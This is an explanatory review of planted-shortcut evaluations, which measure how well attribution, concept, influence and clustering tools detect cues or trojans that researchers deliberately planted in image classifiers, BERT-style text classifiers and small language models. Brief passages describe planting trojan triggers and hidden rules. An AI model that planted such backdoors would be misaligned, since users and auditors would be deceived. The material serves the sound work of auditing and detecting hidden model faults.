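# How reliably discovery tools find real shortcuts in planted-shortcut evaluations

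## What a planted-shortcut evaluation is

A planted-shortcut evaluation tests a tool meant to reveal what a machine-learning model relies on. Researchers train a model to depend on something irrelevant to its task, confirm that it does, and then see whether the tool, or a person using it, finds the dependence. Because they planted the dependence themselves, they can count what the tool misses, which they can't do for an ordinary model.

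Such a fault is usually called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as use in the real world. In a later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) make a distinction that matters more for testing tools. They treat a correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature as a fact about the data, and speak of a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. So a shortcut is a model's reliance on a cue, which is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour are other names for roughly the same thing. Delzer and Bender (2026),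 in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community that uses their own term.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Radiologists estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, and a neural network can learn to sort such X-rays into five age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every pre-puberty image in a training set of about 12,000 hand X-rays. A network trained on the altered images can classify those cases correctly by detecting the tag, without using any information about the bones. The tag is the cue, and the network's reliance on it is the shortcut. Someone who knows the subject has to judge that a hospital's initials have no bearing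 on a child's age, because statistics alone cannot establish this.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network could identify the source hospital system for more than 99.9% of chest X-rays from two of three systems, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%), so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the disease. The researchers then varied the pneumonia rates at these two sites in the training data. When the rates were equal, a pneumonia detector scored 0.739 on new images from the two sites and 0.732 on images from a third (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two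 sites and 0.641 on images from the third.

A shortcut also affects which examples a model gets wrong. A slice is a group of examples that share a describable property, and a failure slice is one on which the model does markedly worse. For the bone-age network, pre-puberty hands without a tag would be one failure slice, and older hands with a tag would be another. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites a more dangerous case, in which models detect collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them and so miss patients who have not yet been treated. Failure slices can have other causes, such as a rare disease subtype or a batch of wrong labels, so finding one does not establish that the model uses a shortcut.

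### Why famous discoveries give no miss rate

The best-known shortcut discovered in an ordinary model is a source tag on horse photos. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both scored well on a standard photo collection. It used a method that divides a model's output score among the input pixels and displays the result as a heat map. For some horse photos, one classifier's heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, on the source tag, which about a fifth of the horse photos carried. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a real horse that seemed to understand human language but was in fact watching its questioners' faces.

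This shows that the tool can work, but it gives very little evidence of how often it does. In the same study, the other classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplane photos. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 object classes by hand. They found it only because they later happened to run a second tool called SpRAy, which clusters the heat maps of a whole dataset. Nobody knows whether SpRAy missed any other shortcuts.

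Calculating a tool's miss rate requires a complete list of the model's shortcuts. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make this point about failure slices in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explaining that a complete list would require checking the model's accuracy on every meaningful subset of the data, which is impractical with real images. There are also few finds to count. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) remark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases.

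The other famous example is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it to be bad so they could test LIME, their method for explaining single predictions by fitting a simple model around one input. It is nevertheless often presented alongside the horse tag as an accidental discovery, as in Delzer and Bender's overview. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students named snow as something the classifier might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from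 10 to 3.

That makes the wolf classifier a small, early planted test, and we can calculate a success rate from it. But nearly half the students found the shortcut from the photos alone. The experiment also had no second classifier that ignored the snow, so we cannot tell whether the same explanations would have made people suspect a sound model.

### The four steps

Later tests differ greatly in detail but follow the same sequence. Researchers plant the cue, verify that the model relies on it, run the tool, and score the result.

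Researchers usually plant shortcuts through the training data, and the method they choose affects the results. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag onto training images. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, associations that make a model give a chosen output whenever a trigger feature appears. For some of these, they added a small patch, such as a smiley, to one training image in 3,000 and changed its label. Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and mislabelled every training image in the groups where they wanted the model to fail. In language models, researchers can plant a whole rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees, each using one to four of ten input fields.

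Models often don't pick up a strong cue, so an evaluation needs to verify that the model uses the planted one. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten in the data, but neither classifier used it. Of ten cues with solid statistical support, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. If a researcher had counted all ten as planted in RoBERTa, the evaluation would have counted four misses against a tool for not finding shortcuts that RoBERTa didn't use.

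To check whether a model relies on the hospital tag, evaluators can add the tag to untagged X-rays and count how often the answer changes to "pre-puberty". Plumb and colleagues also tried to show that their models had no faults except the planted ones, with accuracy of about 99% outside the planted groups and near zero inside them. Models can rely on some shortcuts more than others. Casper and colleagues' most effective trigger, an elephant-skin texture, worked on every validation image, while the presence of a fork worked on only 30.8%, so missing the fork is arguably a smaller failing for a discovery tool.

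Then the researchers run the tool and compare the results with a baseline that doesn't use it. Zhong and colleagues gave each automated auditor ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. Auditors with no tool output set the baseline, and only accuracy above it counts as the tool's contribution. The wolf experiment's before-and-after design was a rough version of this comparison.

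Scoring turns the tool's output into a verdict, and the rule depends on what the tool produces. For a heat map, the scorer can measure how closely the bright region matches the place where the tag is. For a proposed slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues take its ten highest-ranked examples and count how many belong to the planted slice. For a person, the question may be whether they name the cue, or whether they still recommend the model. Whatever the rule, there are four possible outcomes:

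| | Tool reports the shortcut | Tool does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the cue** | Hit: the tool exposes the hospital tag | Miss: the tag goes unnoticed |
| **Model does not rely on the cue** | False alarm: the tool blames a tag the model ignores | Correct silence |

The recovery rate is the share of hits in the top row. It means little without the bottom row, since a tool that flagged every tag would recover every planted tag. To fill the bottom row, researchers need models that they have checked and found free of the shortcut, and many studies have no such models. Benchmarks of slice finders often report a different figure, the share of the tool's reports that are wrong. That share depends on how many reports the tool makes as well as on how good they are.

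Both kinds of error can be hard to recognise even in a planted test. A model trained on real photos may have failure slices that nobody planted, so a tool that misses the planted slice may have found a genuine one instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by adding simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice are random. A tool that finds nothing can also be hard to judge. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search stage of their tool to a set of human preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests for one category of prompts. The category may contain no surface cue, or it may contain one that the tool cannot express, and without a planted cue there is no way to tell which.

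### The tools under test

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, often displaying the scores as a heat map. If a model relies on hospital tags in X-rays, the tag should score high. Concept methods measure how sensitive an output class is to whatever a user-collected set of examples has in common, such as the tags in a set of tagged X-rays. Training-example ranking lists the training images that most affect the model's error on a given test image. If the list for a tagged X-ray contains mostly other tagged X-rays, the model may be relying on the tag.

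Slice finders typically represent each example as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together, then look for clusters on which the model does badly, without needing labels for the groups. Feature synthesis constructs an input from scratch that drives the model towards a chosen output, so it can in principle produce a trigger that appears in none of the user's data. Casper and colleagues stress that attribution cannot do this because it can only score features already in the input.

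White-box readouts of a language model use its internal activations or gradients, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues compare white-box readouts including gradient scores for each input field, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into words), sparse autoencoders (which break activations into separate features) and circuit tracing (which tracks how one feature influences the next).

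### Known and unknown cues

Several of these tools leave a choice to the user, who may need to suspect the shortcut already to choose well. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this applies to the hospital tag. A heat map exposes the tag most directly when the user requests one for a tagged X-ray and for the output class associated with the tag. A concept method requires the user to have thought of hospital tags and collected examples of them. A ranking of training images helps if the user starts from a tagged test image and notices that the results also have tags.

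In a known-cue test, the tester makes these choices knowing what is in the model, so the test measures whether a tool can confirm a suspicion. In an unknown-cue test, nobody tells the user which cue the model relies on. This is much closer to the position of an engineer who has to approve somebody else's model. Success with a known cue is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find an unknown one, but failure with a known cue counts against the tool in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues simulate the unknown case by comparing heat maps from a network that relies on a tag and one that doesn't, using X-rays without tags. If the two sets look alike, a user who has no tagged X-rays can't tell from the heat maps that the first network relies on the tag. They also ran a study with 200 people, in which they warned one group about possible cues but not the other.

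Many tests fall in between. The students in the wolf experiment did not know about the snow, but the ten photos they saw included the two most revealing mistakes. Casper and colleagues gave images that already contained the trigger to the attribution tools but not to the synthesis tools. Slice finders work without group labels, but in the automated benchmarks a program that knows the planted slice recognises it, whereas in practice a person would have to. Zhong and colleagues' auditors do not know the rule, but they see the names of all ten fields it could involve, so they have far fewer possibilities to search than someone working out which visible features of an X-ray a network might be using.

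## Explanation methods tested on a cue the tester knows

Known-cue tests are the easiest kind of planted test, because the explanation only has to point at the cue. Adebayo and colleagues note in their 2022 work on hospital tags that explanation methods have often succeeded with cues that were already known or suspected, but the published scores are more mixed. The scores also come from older classifiers: convolutional networks for images, and for text either LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time, or BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. They do not measure how well the same methods work on today's large language models.

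### Checking that the model needs the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the birds from the dogs. To check that the network used the backgrounds, they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals, and it sorted 97% of them correctly.

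They then compared the heat maps of 15 attribution methods with two ideal maps, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The plain ideal map gives all the credit to the background. The weighted ideal map adjusts the plain one by the heat map for the same background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted map, and the researchers concluded that attribution can expose a background shortcut. Against the plain map, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, the two best methods on the weighted map, scored below 0.08.

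Neither ideal map is quite fair. The weighted map comes partly from the heat maps under test, so a high score may only mean that a method produces much the same heat map with and without the animal. The plain map marks the whole sky as important, so it penalises a method that highlights only a few informative patches of sky.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network to answer correctly, but the network may also be using the animal. A model they trained on the same data was accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. So a correct heat map could highlight the dog and still fail the test. Cutting out the dog also leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background carries information about the animal.

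For their own test, the researchers collected 1,200 photos of each of several bird species, paired species that are easy to confuse, and kept or flipped each label at random so that the bird did not predict the label. They then altered only the images whose new label was positive, so a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. They used five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a dimmed centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, and a vertical stripe with random noise. Of 100 networks, 70 reached at least 95% accuracy, and the researchers scored the explanations of those 70.

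The score is the share of attribution that falls inside the region where the alteration can appear. Since these networks rely almost entirely on that region, the score should be close to 100%. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates what each part of an input contributes by comparing many combinations of parts, scored highest. On average, 69% of its attribution fell in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

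Results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. The methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, although a network can reasonably predict "negative" because the watermark's usual place is empty. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each alteration was, for instance by changing the height of the watermark's type from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP attributed more importance to larger watermarks, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend with visibility. The researchers point out that people need these tools most for cues that are hard to see.

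Even an explanation method with a perfect score might not help someone who didn't know the cue. When the cue is a dimmed centre, the correct heat map highlights the middle of the photo, which is usually where the bird is. The tester would count that map as a success, but someone who didn't know about the dimming would think the network was using the bird.

In a further experiment the researchers preserved each original label with probability *r*, which they raised from one half towards 1, so the bird kept some of its predictive value. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, gives the credit the alteration should then get. It averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the network is always right. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, the bird alone gives at most 80%, and the alteration gives 100%. The alteration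 therefore adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes last. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points to be shared, or 70% of the credit. In general the alteration should get a share of at least 1.5 − *r*. SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values, gave watermarks less credit as *r* rose, but its credit for the other alterations showed no such trend.

### Scoring a ranking of words

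In text, the cue can be a rule about several words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted such rules in classifiers for short film reviews, long film reviews and toxic Wikipedia comments. They used tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, written #0 and #1. In the simplest version, either token alone determines the label. In the "token in context" version, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also added single tokens to ordinary training examples so that neither token alone determined the label.

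The researchers checked that the classifiers relied on the planted rule by testing them on texts whose labels followed it. Every classifier trained with the rule scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have given the label away.

The main score, precision@*k*, is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens that are planted ones, where *k* is the number of tokens in the rule:

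$$p@k=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{planted}(x)\right|$$

Here *D* is the set of test texts. Suppose it contains only two reviews and the rule is an ordered pair of tokens, so *k* = 2. In the review "the #1 plot drags but #0 the cast shines", an attribution method ranks #1 highest and "drags" second, so it finds one of the two planted tokens. In the other review, it ranks both planted tokens at the top. Across the two reviews it finds three of the four planted tokens, which gives a score of 0.75.

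A method that always finds one token of the pair and never the other gets a precision of 0.5, but someone reading its highlights would wrongly conclude that #1 alone makes a review positive. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to collect all the planted tokens. If #0 came sixth in the example, that review would count as 6, where a perfect ranking gives 2. For an LSTM with an ordered pair in short reviews, one gradient method had a precision of 0.51 but a mean rank of 15, close to the 17 of a random ranking, because it put one token near the top and the other far down.

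Even an explanation with a precision of 1 does not reveal the rule, because two highlighted tokens look the same whether or not their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual words cannot show how the words interact.

### Why the best method keeps changing

The table gives precision on the short reviews for several methods that Bastings and colleagues compared. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, and the user has to choose how to turn that list into one score. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so the user has to choose what counts as blank. For text, LIME removes random sets of words and fits its simple model to the network's resulting outputs.

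| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the list | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as blank | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as blank | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
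| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Someone who tested only the LSTM would choose gradient times input, which is nearly the worst choice for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that let signals skip past layers, but they did not test this. They also trained each classifier only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

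The top two rows use the same gradients, but taking the average lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, which lowers precision for a single token in BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. Working at about the same time, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single planted tokens in short reviews only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the use of averages. A reader could have taken that result as evidence against gradient methods in general. LIME's precision also depends on how many altered texts it uses. For a single token in toxic comments, its precision with BERT was 0.67 with 100 altered texts and 0.98 with 1,000.

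Image methods have similar settings. In the bird and dog test, SmoothGrad scored 0.63 against the plain ideal map. Squaring its values cut the score to 0.063, probably because squaring concentrates a map on a few pixels. However, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a planted-shortcut model based on that test and found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients outperformed the ordinary version on the paper's own measures of faithfulness.

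Results also depend on the cue, even when the model and settings are fixed. On long reviews, gradient times input found every single planted token in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the label depended on a token in context. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found the same kind of dependence in medical images. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added a cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The cue was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting block that hid part of the lower image. Classifiers trained with the cue in more of the positive images did better on test data with the same flaw, and at 100% they were almost perfect. To check directly that the classifier used the cue, the researchers scored explanations only on images where adding it reversed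 the classifier's prediction.

Sun and colleagues' main score is the share of the cue's pixels that fall among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. A random map would score about 0.1. They also compared the heat maps for each image with and without the cue, since these should differ if the cue changed the answer. Of five methods applied to an ordinary network, SHAP did best overall. It was extremely good at finding tags but poor at finding the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that their version of SHAP scores patches of the image, and a patch can easily cover a whole tag. Zhou and colleagues got their good result with a different version of SHAP, based on gradients, so the two results are effectively for different methods.

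Attri-Net, a classifier that makes its decisions from the same maps it displays, had the best balance across all three cues. Only its maps showed the bright lines in a form people could recognise. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays of enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the classifier's overall picture of that condition. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for edema, where nobody had planted it, so a test that checked only the planted association would have missed it. The researchers think the classifier used the text for edema as well because the two conditions tend to occur together.

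### High scores without a real connection to the model

An explanation can highlight a tag simply because tags stand out. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, scored 0.82 against the weighted map in the bird and dog test, about as well as most other methods. But Adebayo and colleagues also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. This destroys what the network has learned, yet the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Sun and colleagues found that the method gave planted cues similar scores whether or not the training data had contained them. A high score from methods like this is therefore not evidence that the model uses the tag.

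Sun and colleagues could see this because they included classifiers trained without any cue. Their control has a weakness, though, because they scored only images on which the cue reversed the classifier's answer, and on those images the cue affects even a classifier trained without it. Bastings and colleagues also trained clean classifiers, but used them to verify the planted rule, not to count false alarms.

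Decoys are another way to catch false alarms. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed the articles in one half of each review to "the" or "a" according to the label. As decoys, they changed the articles in the other half without regard to the label. They then tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Nearly all of these models selected the right articles when there were no decoys, but with decoys, one version often chose articles that had nothing to do with the label and missed some that did.

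They also tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an LSTM's summary of a text and which some researchers read as explanations. When the label determined all the articles in a review, the network was over 97% accurate, yet only 8.6% of its attention went to articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. In one run with decoys, attention went only to the informative articles, which would have counted as a success on its own, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers trained the same model ten more times.

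Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using an explanation method on a real model, investigators train a similar model that must rely on a known feature and check whether the method finds it. Because the rankings vary so much, this test model would need to have the same architecture, settings and kind of cue as the real one. The architecture and settings are easy to copy, but the investigator doesn't yet know what kind of cue the real model uses.

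### Finding the shortcut across a whole dataset

All these scores come from inputs the tester chose. In practice, Delzer and Bender observe, a tester would have to look at a great many heat maps before concluding that a model has no shortcut, because many inputs do not contain the cue. Their April 2026 study tested whether SpRAy, a tool that clusters heat maps, could label every image by whether it contained the cue. Several methods for repairing a model need those labels.

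They again used small image networks, this time with nine datasets, eight of which had 1,000 images for training and validation and a strong planted correlation. In the simplest case, the network judged the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the cue. The network's accuracy was 1.8% on the worst of the four combinations of class and cue, so it clearly relied on the background. SpRAy worked well here. In each group it identified, 82% to 100% of the images had the correct label.

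SpRAy did much worse with harder cues. For four of the nine datasets, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels. These included both versions of a task in which gender was the cue for blond hair, although the networks relied less on the cue there, with 38% and 41% accuracy on the worst group. In a task about smiling, the cue was how opaque a watermark was. Only ten people who were not smiling had an opaque watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in that group, but only six of them belonged there. This is a surprisingly poor result for a method that became known for exposing a source tag on horse photos. Delzer and Bender point out that the horse tag was either present or absent, while their watermark was on every image and varied continuously.

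Such errors make repairs less effective. One repair method penalises a network for responding to the cue. On the smiling task, it raised average accuracy across the four groups from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels.

Knowing the planted cue also helped Delzer and Bender get these results. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they inspected many plots by eye and drew the clusters themselves. They tried different network layers and settings until the groups matched the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have reached the same results. Heat maps that looked clear on individual face photos often led to bad clusters.

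Sometimes SpRAy grouped images by a feature other than the planted cue. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, where the planted cue was the colour of the stain, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the blond hair task, it often grouped photos by background colour. Both features may be real shortcuts that the researchers introduced by accident when they selected the images. The researchers had no labels for either feature, so they could not check.

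## Explanation methods tested on a cue the user does not know

Delzer and Bender could keep adjusting SpRAy until its groups matched the cue because they had planted the cue themselves. An engineer who has to approve someone else's network can't do this without knowing the cue. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments around such an engineer, who doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag. They tested feature attribution, a concept method and training-example ranking, and concluded that none reliably reveals a cue the user doesn't already suspect. That conclusion is probably right, but the heat-map scores support it less directly than the paper suggests.

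### Shortcut networks and normal networks

The experiments used three sets of images: the hand X-rays from the bone-age task, knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted a tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background as a cue in a single class of each set. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible cues and the blur as non-visible.

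To check that a network relied on its cue, they defined a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with cue})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* is an image without the cue, and *j* is the class that goes with the cue. If a network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and pasting in the tag changes 90 of those predictions to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9.

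Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points and averaged the results. The experiments therefore compare only networks that nearly always follow the cue with networks that nearly always ignore it. A real network that followed the tag in 40% of cases would probably be harder to catch. A "normal" network may also have shortcuts other than these three.

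### What the three measures compare

Each measure scores how similar two explanations are. For heat maps, the measure is SSIM, the visual similarity score from the bird and dog test, which is 1 for identical images.

| Measure | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Shortcut network, image with the cue | Ideal map that credits only the cue |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut network, image without the cue | Normal network, image without the cue |
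| False alarm | Normal network, image with the cue | Shortcut network, image with the cue |

A high known-cue detection score is good. A high cause-for-concern score is bad, despite the name, because it means the shortcut network's map gives the user no reason to worry. A high false-alarm score is also bad, because it means a sound network's map resembles a faulty one's. The researchers also directly compared the normal network's map for an image containing the cue to the ideal map, and the last column below gives those scores. All scores are for the tag.

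| Images and method | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees, gradients | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
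| Dogs, gradients | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

When the tag is present on hand X-rays, the shortcut network's plain-gradient maps score 0.65 against the ideal map and 0.51 against the normal network's maps. When the tag is absent, the two networks' maps score 0.37 against each other. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the 0.65 score that attribution can detect a visible cue the user already knows about. They conclude from the other two scores that attribution is more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn a user who sees no tagged images.

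The last column makes even the known-cue result look weaker. With plain gradients, a network that ignores the tag still scores 0.56 against a map that marks only the tag, so the shortcut adds only 0.09. With integrated gradients it adds 0.21, the largest gain of the four methods on hands. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gains almost nothing on knees, scoring 0.49 for the shortcut network and 0.48 for the normal one. On the dog photos, plain gradients score higher for the normal network than for the shortcut network.

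### A cue that heat maps miss even when the user knows it

The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag, but all four attribution methods failed on the blur. Known-cue detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on hands, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three sets of images. Guided Backpropagation, the best method for the tag on hands, was the worst for the blur. Even an engineer who suspected that the network relied on a blurred background would get little confirmation from heat maps of blurred images.

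There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The ideal map for the blur presumably covers the whole background, so it may be too strict, like the plain ideal map in the bird and dog test. The paper's appendix also has a second table for the blur on hand X-rays, which appears to report the same comparison but gives 0.70 for gradients where the first gives 0.21. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, though the two tables roughly agree for the tag. However, the text supports the low figures, and Zhou and colleagues' weak results for less visible alterations are consistent with them.

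### Concepts and training examples

The concept method was TCAV. It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the user's example images from other images, then measures how much a class score changes as the activations move in that direction. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist annotated the regions that clinicians inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, with 325 images for each concept.

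Adebayo and colleagues compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. When they included the planted cue as a concept, the test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they used only the clinical concepts, it found no significant difference between shortcut and normal networks for any cue. A radiologist who tested the wrist and every finger joint would therefore get no hint that the network was using a tag. However, the lack of a significant difference is limited evidence that none exists, because a test with too little data can miss a real one.

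The false-alarm result for TCAV is harder to interpret. The test found no significant difference between the two kinds of network on images with the cue, a bad sign by the measure's own definition. The researchers still took this as evidence that TCAV raises few false alarms, reasoning that the normal networks showed no reliance on the cues.

Users would not have to guess the concepts if a tool could generate them. One such tool, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so it can identify the tag as a concept only if the tag becomes its own segment. When the researchers tried ACE's segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

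To rank training examples, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image would change if a given training image had more weight. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so they applied the method to a simpler linear model trained to imitate each network. The outputs of the linear model and the network had a correlation of 0.87.

When the test image contained the cue, the rankings for shortcut networks had more training images with the cue near the top. This happened for all three cues, so ranking was the only one of the three approaches that responded to a known blur. But as with the tag, the user has to start from a test image that contains the cue.

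A common measure of such rankings could mislead the user. It is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, and it assumes that a good network treats images of one class as similar. For a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, a shortcut network ranks other tagged X-rays highly, which all belong to the pre-puberty class. This raises the share, so the faulty network looks better than the sound one. On images without the cue, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of network.

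### Does 0.37 mean that the heat maps look alike?

Adebayo and colleagues argue that heat maps fail to reveal an unknown tag because the shortcut network's maps resemble a normal network's when the tag is absent. But under their rule of thumb for SSIM, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients have cause-for-concern scores for the tag of between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three sets of images, so by the paper's own standard the two networks produce clearly different heat maps.

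Only Guided Backpropagation produces similar maps, with scores from 0.64 to 0.75. This similarity probably has little to do with the tag, because the method's maps barely depend on what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows this for a hand X-ray from the same bone-age challenge. The method's maps for a trained network and for one with random weights are virtually indistinguishable.

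The rule of thumb is also only a convention. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that unrelated images usually score close to zero. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.5 to separate similar maps from dissimilar ones, while *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if they score at least 0.99.

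A more useful standard would be the similarity between the heat maps of two normal networks. None of the three measures includes this comparison, although the researchers trained five normal networks and could have made it. Other research suggests this similarity could be low. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 ordinary photos. The two networks' gradient maps for the same image had an average SSIM of 0.163, and their integrated-gradient maps averaged 0.270.

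Results are similar for medical images. Arun and colleagues, including Adebayo, trained the same kind of network twice on chest X-rays. SmoothGrad maps from the two networks scored 0.176 in one collection and 0.270 in another. For comparison, plain gradient maps of *different* X-rays from a single network scored 0.20 to 0.24.

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much gradient maps varied across 30 networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. The spread around the average map was roughly twice as large as the average itself. Some variation remained even when all the networks started from the same weights.

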